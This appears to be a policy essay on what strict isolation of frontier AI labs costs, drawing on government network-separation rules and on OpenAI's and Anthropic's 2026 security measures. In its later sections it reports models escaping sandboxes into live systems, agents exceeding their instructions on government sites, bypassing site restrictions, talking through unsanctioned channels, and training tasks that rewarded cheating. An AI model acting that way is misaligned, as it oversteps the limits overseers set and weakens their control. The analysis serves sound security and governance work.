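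None of the three governments said it gave up strict separation because staff were bypassing it. Yip's testimony about personal phones comes closest, but he mentioned them as one difficulty among several. The officials who changed the rules mostly cited services they could not provide and tools they could not use. Secret workarounds may still have influenced them, since few officials would want to admit that staff had been bypassing a mandatory control for years.

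### Failure or adjustment

Whether loosening a separation rule counts as failure depends on the rule's purpose. If the aim was to keep every office computer off the internet, Japan has partly abandoned it and South Korea is preparing to. But if the aim was to protect citizens' records and the systems that move money, the governments have so far kept most of that protection and moved the boundary closer to those records and systems.

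The second reading fits the evidence better. Singapore planned to test virtual browsers on a small group before deciding about others. South Korea tried cloud software at 32 firms before making the exemption general, and Japan required extra monitoring from municipalities that chose a looser design. Governments would probably not have taken this much care over substitutes if they were abandoning a control that had failed.

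A critic could argue that the original boundary was always too wide, that for a decade South Korea hampered developers who had no access to customer data, and that calling the correction a successful adjustment is too generous. The criticism is a strong one, especially where the developers are concerned. Judging it properly would require knowing how many attacks the wide boundary prevented. It would help to compare South Korean banks with similar banks in countries that left the choice to firms, although those countries differ in many other ways, including how much North Korean hackers target them.

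How wide an AI laboratory should make its isolation boundary depends partly on which decisions it can reverse. A bank can let one department use a cloud program and withdraw permission if something goes wrong. A laboratory can do the same with a reference library or a chat system, but not with model weights, because a leak of those is permanent. It would therefore do well to put the weights behind a boundary it expects never to relax, and to make that boundary narrow enough that researchers rarely have reason to ask for exceptions when their tools change. The SL5 draft partly does this with its enclaves, but its outer network cuts all development of protected models off from the internet, which makes it much more like the wide separation that South Korea and Japan later loosened.

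South Korea will be the next test of whether strict separation lasts. Hwang urged the authorities to focus less on setting a deadline and more on examining each firm's internal controls and the outside systems it connects to. The country will have adjusted its separation rule if banks must show that their new defences work before they reconnect anything important, but it will have abandoned separation if they reconnect customer databases to meet a timetable.

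## What frontier AI laboratories have paid so far

The experience of South Korea's banks, Singapore's hospitals and the Pentagon could be a poor guide for an AI laboratory, because a laboratory's most expensive resource is computing hardware, AI agents do a growing share of its work, and it has to contain its own models as well as keep out thieves. OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened isolation in 2026, and their partial accounts of what they gave up provide some direct evidence to compare with the older cases.

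### Restrictions on OpenAI's staff

OpenAI's first reported measures, in 2025, included limiting employees' access to sensitive projects, keeping some proprietary technology on offline systems and installing fingerprint scanners in its offices, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats*. Only approved staff could discuss its o1 model in shared office areas. Digital Watch's *OpenAI locks down operations after DeepSeek model concerns* adds that employees needed approval to use the internet, and that the company called its practice of compartmentalizing information "information tenting".

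Both outlets connect the measures to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had allegedly built a competing model by distillation, or training on the outputs of a stronger model. Offline servers would do little to prevent distillation, which only requires answers from the public product. They would do more to protect training techniques, which a rival cannot easily learn by questioning a chatbot.

These restrictions closely resemble the older cases of compartmentalisation and network separation, so they should slow communication and imports in the same ways. Neither outlet gives a figure for lost work. The restrictions also seem to have been much less extensive than a company-wide air gap.

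Anthropic has not adopted a full air gap either. Ziyad Edher, who works on its infrastructure and security, spoke at a 2026 security conference about protecting model weights when a true air gap is impractical for remote research, according to Conference Intel's summary, *So you think you can airgap?* (2026). The SL5 draft would require the kind of air gap that Edher considers impractical, so the nearest evidence about working under one still comes from SCIFs and similar places.

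### The halt after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI immediately halted all work on its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Engineers fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the halted workloads one at a time to decide which could safely restart.

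OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the statement, as were many other workloads, which engineers first had to move to environments that met the new security standard. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

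OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no sum of money or number of weeks. The company had reasons both to exaggerate and to understate these effects. Lawmakers were pressing AI developers to slow down, which gave it a reason to publicize its sacrifices, while competitors would have liked to know exactly how far behind schedule it was. The statement is good evidence that isolation slowed research at a leading laboratory, but it does not show by how much.

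OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. This order shortens the wait for safety teams and lengthens it for others, but the whole move takes just as long. Suppose engineers have 40 workloads to move, ten of them for safety research, and can move five a week. In random order, the average workload would be ready after four and a half weeks. With safety first, the safety workloads would be ready after an average of one and a half weeks and the others after five and a half. A laboratory that let the teams that complained loudest go first could easily delay the research it most needed in an emergency.

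On 7 August the company also slowed development of Astra, a forthcoming model, because early evidence suggested that it might have a critical level of skill at cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra played no part in the Hugging Face incident. The company's safety framework required it to wait until it had the right safeguards, so it would have delayed Astra even if every test environment had worked perfectly.

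### A second pause and an offline copy of the web

In late September OpenAI stopped its main training again, for 11 days according to *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (程, 2026). *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) attributes the pause to a configuration mistake that let a model reach the live web on 20 September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) instead reports that the decision came hours after the company disclosed, on 25 September, that its agents had acted beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer. Both problems may have contributed. The company told reporters it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

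OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, so it suspended important training for roughly a third of the time between 21 July, when it disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and early October. That fraction excludes the largest run, which was on hold for longer, and does not account for the work that continued.

During the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Unlike a pause, this documentation would take researchers' time on every run, even when nothing went wrong.

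In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI announced a more lasting change on 23 October. Its most advanced models would no longer have live internet access during training and would instead search and browse a stored copy of the web.

Frontier models need practice at finding information, operating websites and using software, as 程 explains. A training environment with nothing to browse would have been simpler to secure, but it would no longer match the work models do after release. The stored copy keeps most of that practice. It is much like the internal mirror that the Alan Turing Institute's designers recommended for software packages, except that models use it, either alongside people or instead of them. Like a mirror, it presumably goes out of date, and a saved page cannot respond to a form or a purchase as a live site would unless someone builds a simulation of it.

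Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much training on the stored web has hurt its models. A fair test would be to train two copies of a small model, one on the stored web and one on a closely supervised live connection, then compare them on live tasks. OpenAI is well placed to do this, although the supervised connection would bring back some of the risk.

OpenAI used its strongest models to attack the new environment before relying on it, and gave them the source code and documentation for its infrastructure. 程 reports that the exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens, worth tens of millions of yuan, or at least a few million dollars. The figure is plausible, since 300 billion tokens at an assumed $10 per million would cost $3 million. The exercise also benefited other companies, because OpenAI sent security fixes to several open-source projects that many of them use.

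The result is still not an air gap. Kitson reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections. OpenAI intends to lift the ban on live access once it has developed stronger security. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, containment in sandboxes (closed test environments) was still the main safeguard for the research stage. The governments that imposed network separation took between six months and eleven years to plan a general loosening, so a few weeks of offline training are very weak evidence of how long the practice will last.

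### Anthropic's limits on evaluations

In early April, before the July incidents, Anthropic's security team started a company-wide programme that took precedence over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

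As part of the programme, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights, among other changes. If all 150 engineers spent ten weeks on the programme, it took about 29 engineer-years. Some of that time went on reliability and privacy, which the company would have wanted anyway.

The programme overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched its own records and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the connection open. The trouble at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant also came through an outside company's connection that the people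 in charge did not know about.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. It went through 141,006 runs and found six that had led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500. A later review of roughly 481 million transcripts raised the number of incidents from three to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. The additional incident dated from January, but nobody found it until August.

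Anthropic's cyber evaluations had resumed under new rules by the end of August. By default, they run in a hardened sandbox that has no internet access and connects only to the model being tested. Testers must verify this configuration before every evaluation and should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision. Evaluators who need internet access can request it, and Anthropic then works with them to determine whether they can reliably stop a model that strays outside its task.

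The isolated tests are less realistic because real attackers use the internet. A model that performs poorly in them might do better with internet access, so a developer could underestimate the danger. Anthropic acknowledged the conflict between realism and risk and called for a wider discussion of how to weigh them, but it did not estimate how much less accurate its evaluations would become. For a safety team, that loss of accuracy may matter more than the extra hours of setup.

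In October, Anthropic went further and cut live web access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions in tests and internal use.

### Separating isolation from monitoring and pausing

The two companies usually describe isolation, monitoring and pauses together, which makes it easy to blame isolation for all the lost work. The disclosures allow a rough separation:

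| | Isolation | Monitoring | Pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rebuilt research environments, stored copy of the web | About 20% of the inference compute it monitors | Two weeks of reinforcement learning, then 11 days of main training |
| Anthropic | Stronger sandboxes, no internet by default in cyber evaluations | Real-time detectors, reviews of past transcripts | All cyber evaluations for a time, riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks |
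| When the loss occurs | Mostly during construction, then through upkeep and less realistic tasks | On every monitored run | After an incident or a worrying test result |

Monitoring is the only item with a published rate. OpenAI's detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates the extra computing at roughly 20 per cent of that used for the monitored inference (running a trained model, as opposed to updating its weights), though the share varies widely between workloads.

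With a fixed number of chips, a 20 per cent overhead reduces the monitored work by about 17 per cent, because only 100 of every 120 units of computing go to the original task. The loss to the whole laboratory is smaller. If monitored inference used half of the laboratory's chips before the overhead was added, the laboratory would need 10 per cent more chips to do the same work, or would have to do about 9 per cent less of everything.

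Little of this overhead results from isolation, because a laboratory that left its models connected to the internet would need to watch them at least as closely. Monitoring also causes some delay. OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot determine within 30 minutes whether the most serious kind of alert is a false alarm. Pausing a single workload is far less disruptive than shutting down the laboratory, as Los Alamos did under the same uncertainty over two disks that had never existed. But false alarms will become more frequent as a laboratory runs more agents, unless the detectors improve at the same pace.

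The pauses are harder to classify. OpenAI used its first one partly to build better isolation, so the delay was in effect construction time taken all at once. If the company had built the same environments a year earlier, it could have moved workloads across gradually and might never have had to pause. This supports the argument in *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* for doing slow preparatory work before it is needed. Yonatan Cale's toy example is running extra network cables through the building and leaving them unplugged.

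Other pauses had little to do with isolation. Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month in April because some of the training tasks rewarded cheating or were impossible to solve honestly, which a stronger sandbox would not have fixed. It flagged more than a tenth of the tasks and reinstated those only after repairs.

Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably also spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face incident. A laboratory considering stronger isolation should weigh the burden of the added barriers against the cost of investigating isolation failures like this one.

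### Idle chips and idle people

In most of the older cases, the main loss from waiting was an employee's time, but a laboratory may lose more from idle chips. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory has 100,000 chips worth $2.50 an hour each and 1,000 researchers who each cost $1 million a year. The chips cost $6 million a day and the researchers about $2.7 million. If an 11-day pause idled everything, the laboratory would lose $66 million in computing and $30 million in staff time.

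A laboratory would rarely lose that much, because chips are easier to reassign than people. A cluster can switch to smaller experiments or to answering customers' questions within hours, while a researcher needs time to become useful on an unfamiliar project. If three-quarters of the computing capacity were moved to equally valuable work, the loss on chips would fall to $16.5 million. OpenAI's smaller runs and product work continued during its first pause, so its actual loss was probably well below the full value of the hardware. The estimate excludes the harm of reaching a result later than a competitor.

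Under the SL5 draft, an engineer could not enter a secure room alone to restart a training run that crashed at 3 a.m. If 10,000 of the hypothetical chips sat idle for six hours until a second person arrived, the laboratory would lose $150,000. Paying someone $1,500 a night to be on duty would cover its cost if it prevented one such delay every 100 nights.

This strengthens the case for designing the system to avoid delays, for example by paying for spare reviewers. A well-run laboratory can therefore probably keep its productivity losses below the older estimates of friction, while a badly run one would lose more than those estimates.

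Money will not remove every constraint, because the SL5 draft would also stop a laboratory from spreading an ordinary training run across distant sites. Neither company's 2026 measures come close to testing that rule.

### When agents do the work

The compliance budget is a theory about people who tire of obstruction. An AI agent can presumably log in 90 times a day without tiring, and it can fill in an import form in seconds. If agents do most of the routine work inside a boundary, hands-on time should matter less than it did for the researcher with her lockers and paper notes.

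Agents still get round barriers. Anthropic warns that when a test target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for another way to complete the task. In a preliminary analysis, it attributes the July incidents partly to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow goal. This closely resembles human workarounds, since an employee who carries in a memory stick is also trying to finish an assigned task. Kitson reports that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another have also communicated through unsanctioned channels.

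One remedy that works for people also applies to models, which is to check that a task is possible before assigning it. Anthropic tells its testing partners to confirm that every challenge is solvable before they give it to a model. The same check could have helped the US Army, which assigned units more training than they had days to complete. But laboratories should not expect a convenient approved route, such as a faster import desk, to be enough to stop agents from bypassing a barrier, because the incentive to bypass it can come from how developers trained the model.

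Laboratories can observe agents much more thoroughly than they can observe staff. Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of transcripts for unauthorised access, while a study of workarounds at a multinational had to rely on what 118 employees chose to report. The one-in-23,500 figure does not measure how often agents defeat isolation, because the internet connection was already open in those runs. Complete records also do not guarantee that anyone acts on them. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, at a time when new tasks were arriving faster than its systems could vet them. The offices in the older studies were similarly overloaded, and more agents would make the overload worse.

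OpenAI's researchers used coding agents more at every stage of research between January and August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, but agents still rarely did high-level planning. A person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

Under strict isolation, those interventions could cause serious delays. Suppose an agent gets stuck at 7 p.m., after the researcher who can help has gone home. At a connected laboratory, she might answer from her phone in two minutes. If she has to be inside a Red Zone, the agent waits until 9 a.m., and dozens of others may wait too. The laboratory can reassign their chips to other jobs overnight, but the research is still delayed by 14 hours. As agents take on more work, restrictions on when and where people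 can work will probably slow research more, even as rules about forms and logins slow it less.

### Running the best model inside the boundary

Delays in getting new tools did much to undermine separation in South Korea, where banks waited months for approval to use AI models that were already out of date. A frontier laboratory can avoid this delay for its own models by installing each one inside the boundary as soon as training finishes. Its staff might then have better AI tools than almost anyone outside.

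A model inside the boundary would also reduce some of the time researchers routinely lose to security steps. In the hypothetical week used earlier, a researcher in an isolated facility lost 240 of her 2,400 minutes to these steps, including 90 spent looking things up. If the model could answer two-thirds of her questions as quickly as a web search, her loss would fall from 10 per cent of the week to 7.5 per cent. Help Net Security reports that agents at OpenAI already handle some troubleshooting that used to go to human support teams, which suggests that the saving is realistic. Researchers could also search the stored copy of the web that OpenAI built for its models.

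The advantage does not extend to everything a laboratory uses. A software package released after a model was trained will not be in its training data, and someone still has to import the package. Code editors, project trackers and design tools usually come from other companies, many of which run them only on their own servers. The laboratory would have to persuade each of these suppliers to provide an offline version, and would then have to maintain it.

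A laboratory also has to contain its own model. After 7 August, OpenAI required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, so even staff inside the boundary could not use it as freely as an ordinary program. In July, OpenAI had stopped frontier models from running code on its research clusters because it could not yet trust the barriers around them. Such a halt points to a more serious problem, because a laboratory that relied on those models to make isolation bearable would lose their help just when its engineers were busiest with repairs. Keeping an older, less capable model available inside the boundary would be a sensible precaution, provided that staff had practised working with it.

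## Whether one laboratory can bear the cost while its rivals do not

Even well-designed isolation will probably reduce a laboratory's output, and its rivals may not face the same loss. South Korea's banks all had to follow the same separation rule, so obeying it put none of them behind a local competitor. No such rule covers AI developers. If only one laboratory isolates its work, it could protect its lead from theft but gradually lose it to companies with looser controls.

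### Forty months to lose a lead

Suppose a laboratory is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and isolation slows its research by 15 per cent while the rival continues at full speed. The lead shrinks by 0.15 months every month. The laboratory loses 1.8 months of its lead in the first year, and the rival catches up after 6 ÷ 0.15 = 40 months.

A thief who copies the weights could wipe out the whole six-month lead at once. Isolation delays the laboratory by 1.8 months, or 30 per cent of that lead, so it saves more of the lead than it loses if it lowers the year's chance of losing the whole lead to theft by more than 30 percentage points. (The exact threshold is a little lower if isolation leaves some risk of theft, because the slower laboratory has less lead left to lose.) If the chance without isolation is only 20 per cent, even perfect isolation would lose more of the lead than it saves.

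These numbers are invented. The 15 per cent lies between the 10 and 30 per cent losses in the hypothetical researcher's week, and a laboratory whose progress depends mainly on chips might lose less. The table shows how many percentage points isolation would have to take off the yearly chance of theft under other assumptions:

| Lead at the start | Research slowed by 5% | Slowed by 15% | Slowed by 30% |
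|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20 | 60 | Cannot pay |
| 6 months | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| 12 months | 5 | 15 | 30 |

A laboratory with a long lead can absorb the slowdown from isolation far more easily than one in a close race. By this calculation, a laboratory level with its rivals has no reason to isolate, because it has no lead to lose to theft.

### What the sum leaves out

The biggest omission is the harm a stolen model could do. A thief might use it for cyberattacks or weapons research, and most of the victims would have no connection with the laboratory. If the laboratory counted that harm as another 12 months of lost lead, the total loss from a theft would be 18 months, and the threshold would fall from 30 points to 10. But a company faces no market pressure to count harm to other people, so a laboratory deciding alone will tend to choose too little isolation.

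The laboratory's commercial incentive may be weaker still, because the calculation treats anyone who steals its model as a competitor. A slow laboratory loses ground to every rival, whereas a foreign intelligence service that steals its model may never take a customer from it.

The calculation also counts every month of delay as a loss, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. On that view, the 1.8 months of delay have some value if the laboratory is in the lead, because the most advanced models anywhere would improve 15 per cent more slowly until the rival caught up. The extra time is less useful if isolation also slows safety work. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a forum post, predicts that security strong enough to stop a state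 would greatly slow both safety and capabilities research.

Isolation could even speed up the race. Coming first is not worth much if the loser can steal the winner's model. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* points out that better security makes winning more valuable, which gives everyone a reason to hurry. The post presents this effect as plausible rather than likely, and no one seems to have estimated its size.

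### Promises that depend on rivals

The leading developers acknowledge this problem in their safety policies. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for any developer whose models could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost, or whose rate of progress has doubled or is expected to double, plausibly because AI is doing the research. This version took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic's policy page still listed it as current on 2 December.

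That recommendation is for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" this and its other industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". Its own plan at the same threshold includes central logs of all critical development work and ambitious security research projects, but no fixed security level. Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

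The distinction already matters in practice. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a 10 November filing that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. By its own account, then, developers in its position should have something like SL4, but it has not promised to meet that standard.

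In an appendix, Anthropic makes firmer commitments for particular situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a model past the same threshold, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This fits the arithmetic, because a laboratory needs a long lead to absorb the slowdown from isolation. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all the competitors at that level have contained those risks, it will match them or delay until it can. To keep either promise, it must know what happens inside other companies, which have good reason to hide it.

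Earlier versions were less conditional. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless measures kept the risks acceptable. It also narrowed the company's security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The larger change came with version 3.0 in February 2026. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company dropped its commitment to pause and turned SL4 into an industry-wide recommendation, but did not lower any protection already in place. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions.

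Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, takes a similar position. Version 3.1, published on 17 April, recommends SL4 for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities for about what the team costs. It adds that this level "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". For models that substantially accelerate AI research, it recommends SL3 and gives "substantial innovation costs" as a reason not to go higher.

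Google's framework has two further provisions that could weaken the recommendation:

- The company may accept a lower level if its security matches or exceeds that of other models with similar capabilities. The framework doesn't specify which other models, so a careless competitor could end up setting the standard.
- Google adopts RAND's goals for each level but not RAND's list of concrete measures. It could therefore claim SL4 without, for example, building output limits into hardware.

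Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The second version, announced the following February, recommended particularly high security for models that can do AI research (Google DeepMind, 2025). Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the latest version raises the security level for misuse risks such as cyberattacks to a new "Level 2+". This level adds defences against insiders and well-resourced criminals, but it is still well short of serious isolation.

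OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European law. It describes security in general terms, citing certifications such as ISO 27001 and measures such as encryption, monitoring and approval by several people. OpenAI sets out its own approach to the most serious risks in a separate Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI publicly acknowledged the change.

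AI Lab Watch, which tracks developers' safety practices, expects companies to abandon their current security plans because strong security is costly. This prediction may be too pessimistic, but AI Lab Watch notes that all the safety policies explicitly allow companies to do this, so it would not be a breach. Neither Anthropic's nor Google's policy recommends a level above SL4, so a laboratory that adopted the SL5 draft would be going further than its competitors have recommended.

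### Why a classified programme can afford to be slow

*Lock Down the Labs*, an essay from *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, criticises laboratories for comparing their security with that of "random tech startups" instead of "key national defense projects". The comparison with defence projects is fair in terms of the threat, but they don't pay for their security in the same way as laboratories.

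A legislature funds an intelligence agency whether or not its analysts work as fast as a commercial firm's. If working in a SCIF makes them 15 per cent slower, the agency can ask for more staff or deliver less, and it does not lose customers to a less secure agency. Defence contractors compete with one another, but all bidders for a classified contract have to meet the same security rules, and they can usually recover much of the expense in the price.

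General Groves put speed first at Los Alamos because he feared a German bomb. Secret weapons programmes like his usually race against other secret programmes, which have guards and compartments of their own. If both sides lose 15 per cent of their productivity to such controls, neither gains on the other. An isolated AI laboratory, by contrast, would be racing against companies whose researchers work from home, and its own researchers could leave to join them.

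The proposed remedies are meant to give AI developers some of the same protection, either by making rivals accept the same restrictions or by having the state take on some of the burden.

### A standard that companies adopt together

If every developer slowed by 15 per cent, none would lose its place. A rival six months behind would need about seven months to reach the leader's current position. Companies could agree to this without legislation, and the SL5 Task Force has already started the technical work. Thiergart and colleagues write that they worked with competitive pressures in mind. They thank security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI for contributing, though those contributors do not necessarily endorse the whole draft.

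A common standard could also get companies to act on their conditional promises. Anthropic will match competitors that have strong protections, and Google considers SL4 worthwhile if the whole field adopts it. Neither will act if each waits for the other, but both could commit to the same date.

Such talks have a forum in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA and the president of OpenAI signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they agreed to internal controls, a team to check those controls, outside auditors and oversight by board committees. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The controls listed in the article concern how models behave and who checks on them, so any standard for isolation would have to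 come from the later meetings.

This remedy depends on a voluntary accord, so a company could quietly drop its isolation and gain 1.8 months a year on those that kept theirs. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and describes the present race for customers and investors as a recipe for the worst outcomes. Outside evaluators working inside each laboratory could at least confirm that it was keeping to the standard, without publishing the details. Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to admit such evaluators.

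### Government rooms and clearances

Governments have secure buildings, investigators and counterintelligence services, and can prosecute people who leak. A private laboratory can't reproduce all of this, however much it spends. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that laboratories may need help through classified contracts, government information about threats and people, or new legal authority. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a forum post, favours a public-private partnership. It puts most laboratories at SL2 or SL3 and estimates that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and massive investment, which companies have little incentive to make themselves.

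Requiring security clearances would shrink the pool of researchers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on a possible national programme, describes insiders as a serious risk and says that a large fraction of the frontier researchers in American laboratories are Chinese nationals. A rule that admitted only cleared citizens would exclude them, although few of them have done anything wrong. The report also warns that Chinese agents could have tampered with parts made abroad, so a national project could not assume that its equipment was secure from the start.

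A more serious fear is that the state would gain too much power. Officials who decide who may enter the building, see the results and talk about them could use the most capable AI in the world in ways that voters never hear about. Outside auditors would need permission from the same officials. An employee who objected might face prison, whereas at a private company she would risk only her job.

Isolation reduces scrutiny even without government involvement. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to share its complete risk reports with all regular-clearance staff. Version 3.4 of the policy requires only that at least 200 employees see them, because the company wants to compartmentalise its most sensitive information further. Other regular-clearance staff get a version with minimal redactions. This restriction is modest, but a classified programme would probably go much further.

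Supporters of government involvement can answer that elected governments are more accountable than company boards, and that legislators can appoint their own inspectors with security clearances. This reply supports limited government help better than it supports a takeover, because a government that vets staff and leases out secure rooms has much less control over a model than one that runs the laboratory.

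### Public money

Most of the harm from a stolen model would fall on people outside the laboratory, so there is a good case for the public to pay part of the cost of preventing theft. Taxpayers fund coastguards for the same reason. A subsidy would suit technologies that every developer needs but none wants to fund alone, such as security features in chips, encryption for long-distance links and better detection of hidden attacks in training data. If the results were open to all, no single company would gain an advantage from the subsidy.

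But a grant cannot help a researcher who needs an idea from a colleague in another compartment. Voters may also wonder why they should support such rich companies. Karpf notes that Anthropic had just made a profit two quarters in a row and was telling investors about a $30 trillion market. A government could answer this objection by renting out secure facilities, although a laboratory that would have paid for isolation anyway would still get a bargain.

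### Rules that bind every developer

A law removes the temptation to defect that a voluntary standard leaves in place. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on how fast AI may be used to improve AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. The same argument for a law would apply to isolation, which the proposal doesn't include.

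Michael Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long. The difference gives a rough idea of how much more delay a developer will accept when its rivals have to accept it too.

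Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. That is about 1.4 months, not much less than the illustrative laboratory loses in a year of isolation. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not panic. A leading laboratory can bear some delay alone, at least once. But Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* quotes Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, as saying of OpenAI's slowdown that keeping humans in charge "will take more than a unilateral temporary pause".

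Critics of binding rules suspect that the rules would protect the leading companies. Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the word "frontier" "functions like a moat". Isolation would add to the leaders' advantage because much of its cost is fixed. If secure buildings and vetting cost $1 billion a year, they would take 2% of the budget of a company that spends $50 billion a year, but half the budget of one that spends $2 billion. Lawmakers could exempt developers whose models fall below a capability threshold, as Anthropic's and Google's policies in effect do.

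A rule about weight security would also miss developers who publish their weights, since published weights can't be stolen. A company could therefore avoid the rule by publishing its weights. Mowshowitz raises a broader version of this problem in *AI #179 Part 2*, arguing that a bill on catastrophic risks can't let people publish any model they like just because it is open.

Amodei thinks stopping AI development is infeasible and that authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first, so his plan is to slow progress in democracies, hold talks with China and keep export controls on it. An American law would leave foreign laboratories free to work at full speed, but it could still be worth having. If it slowed American laboratories by 15 per cent, a foreign developer that started 12 months behind would need 80 months to catch up, unless it stole the model first.
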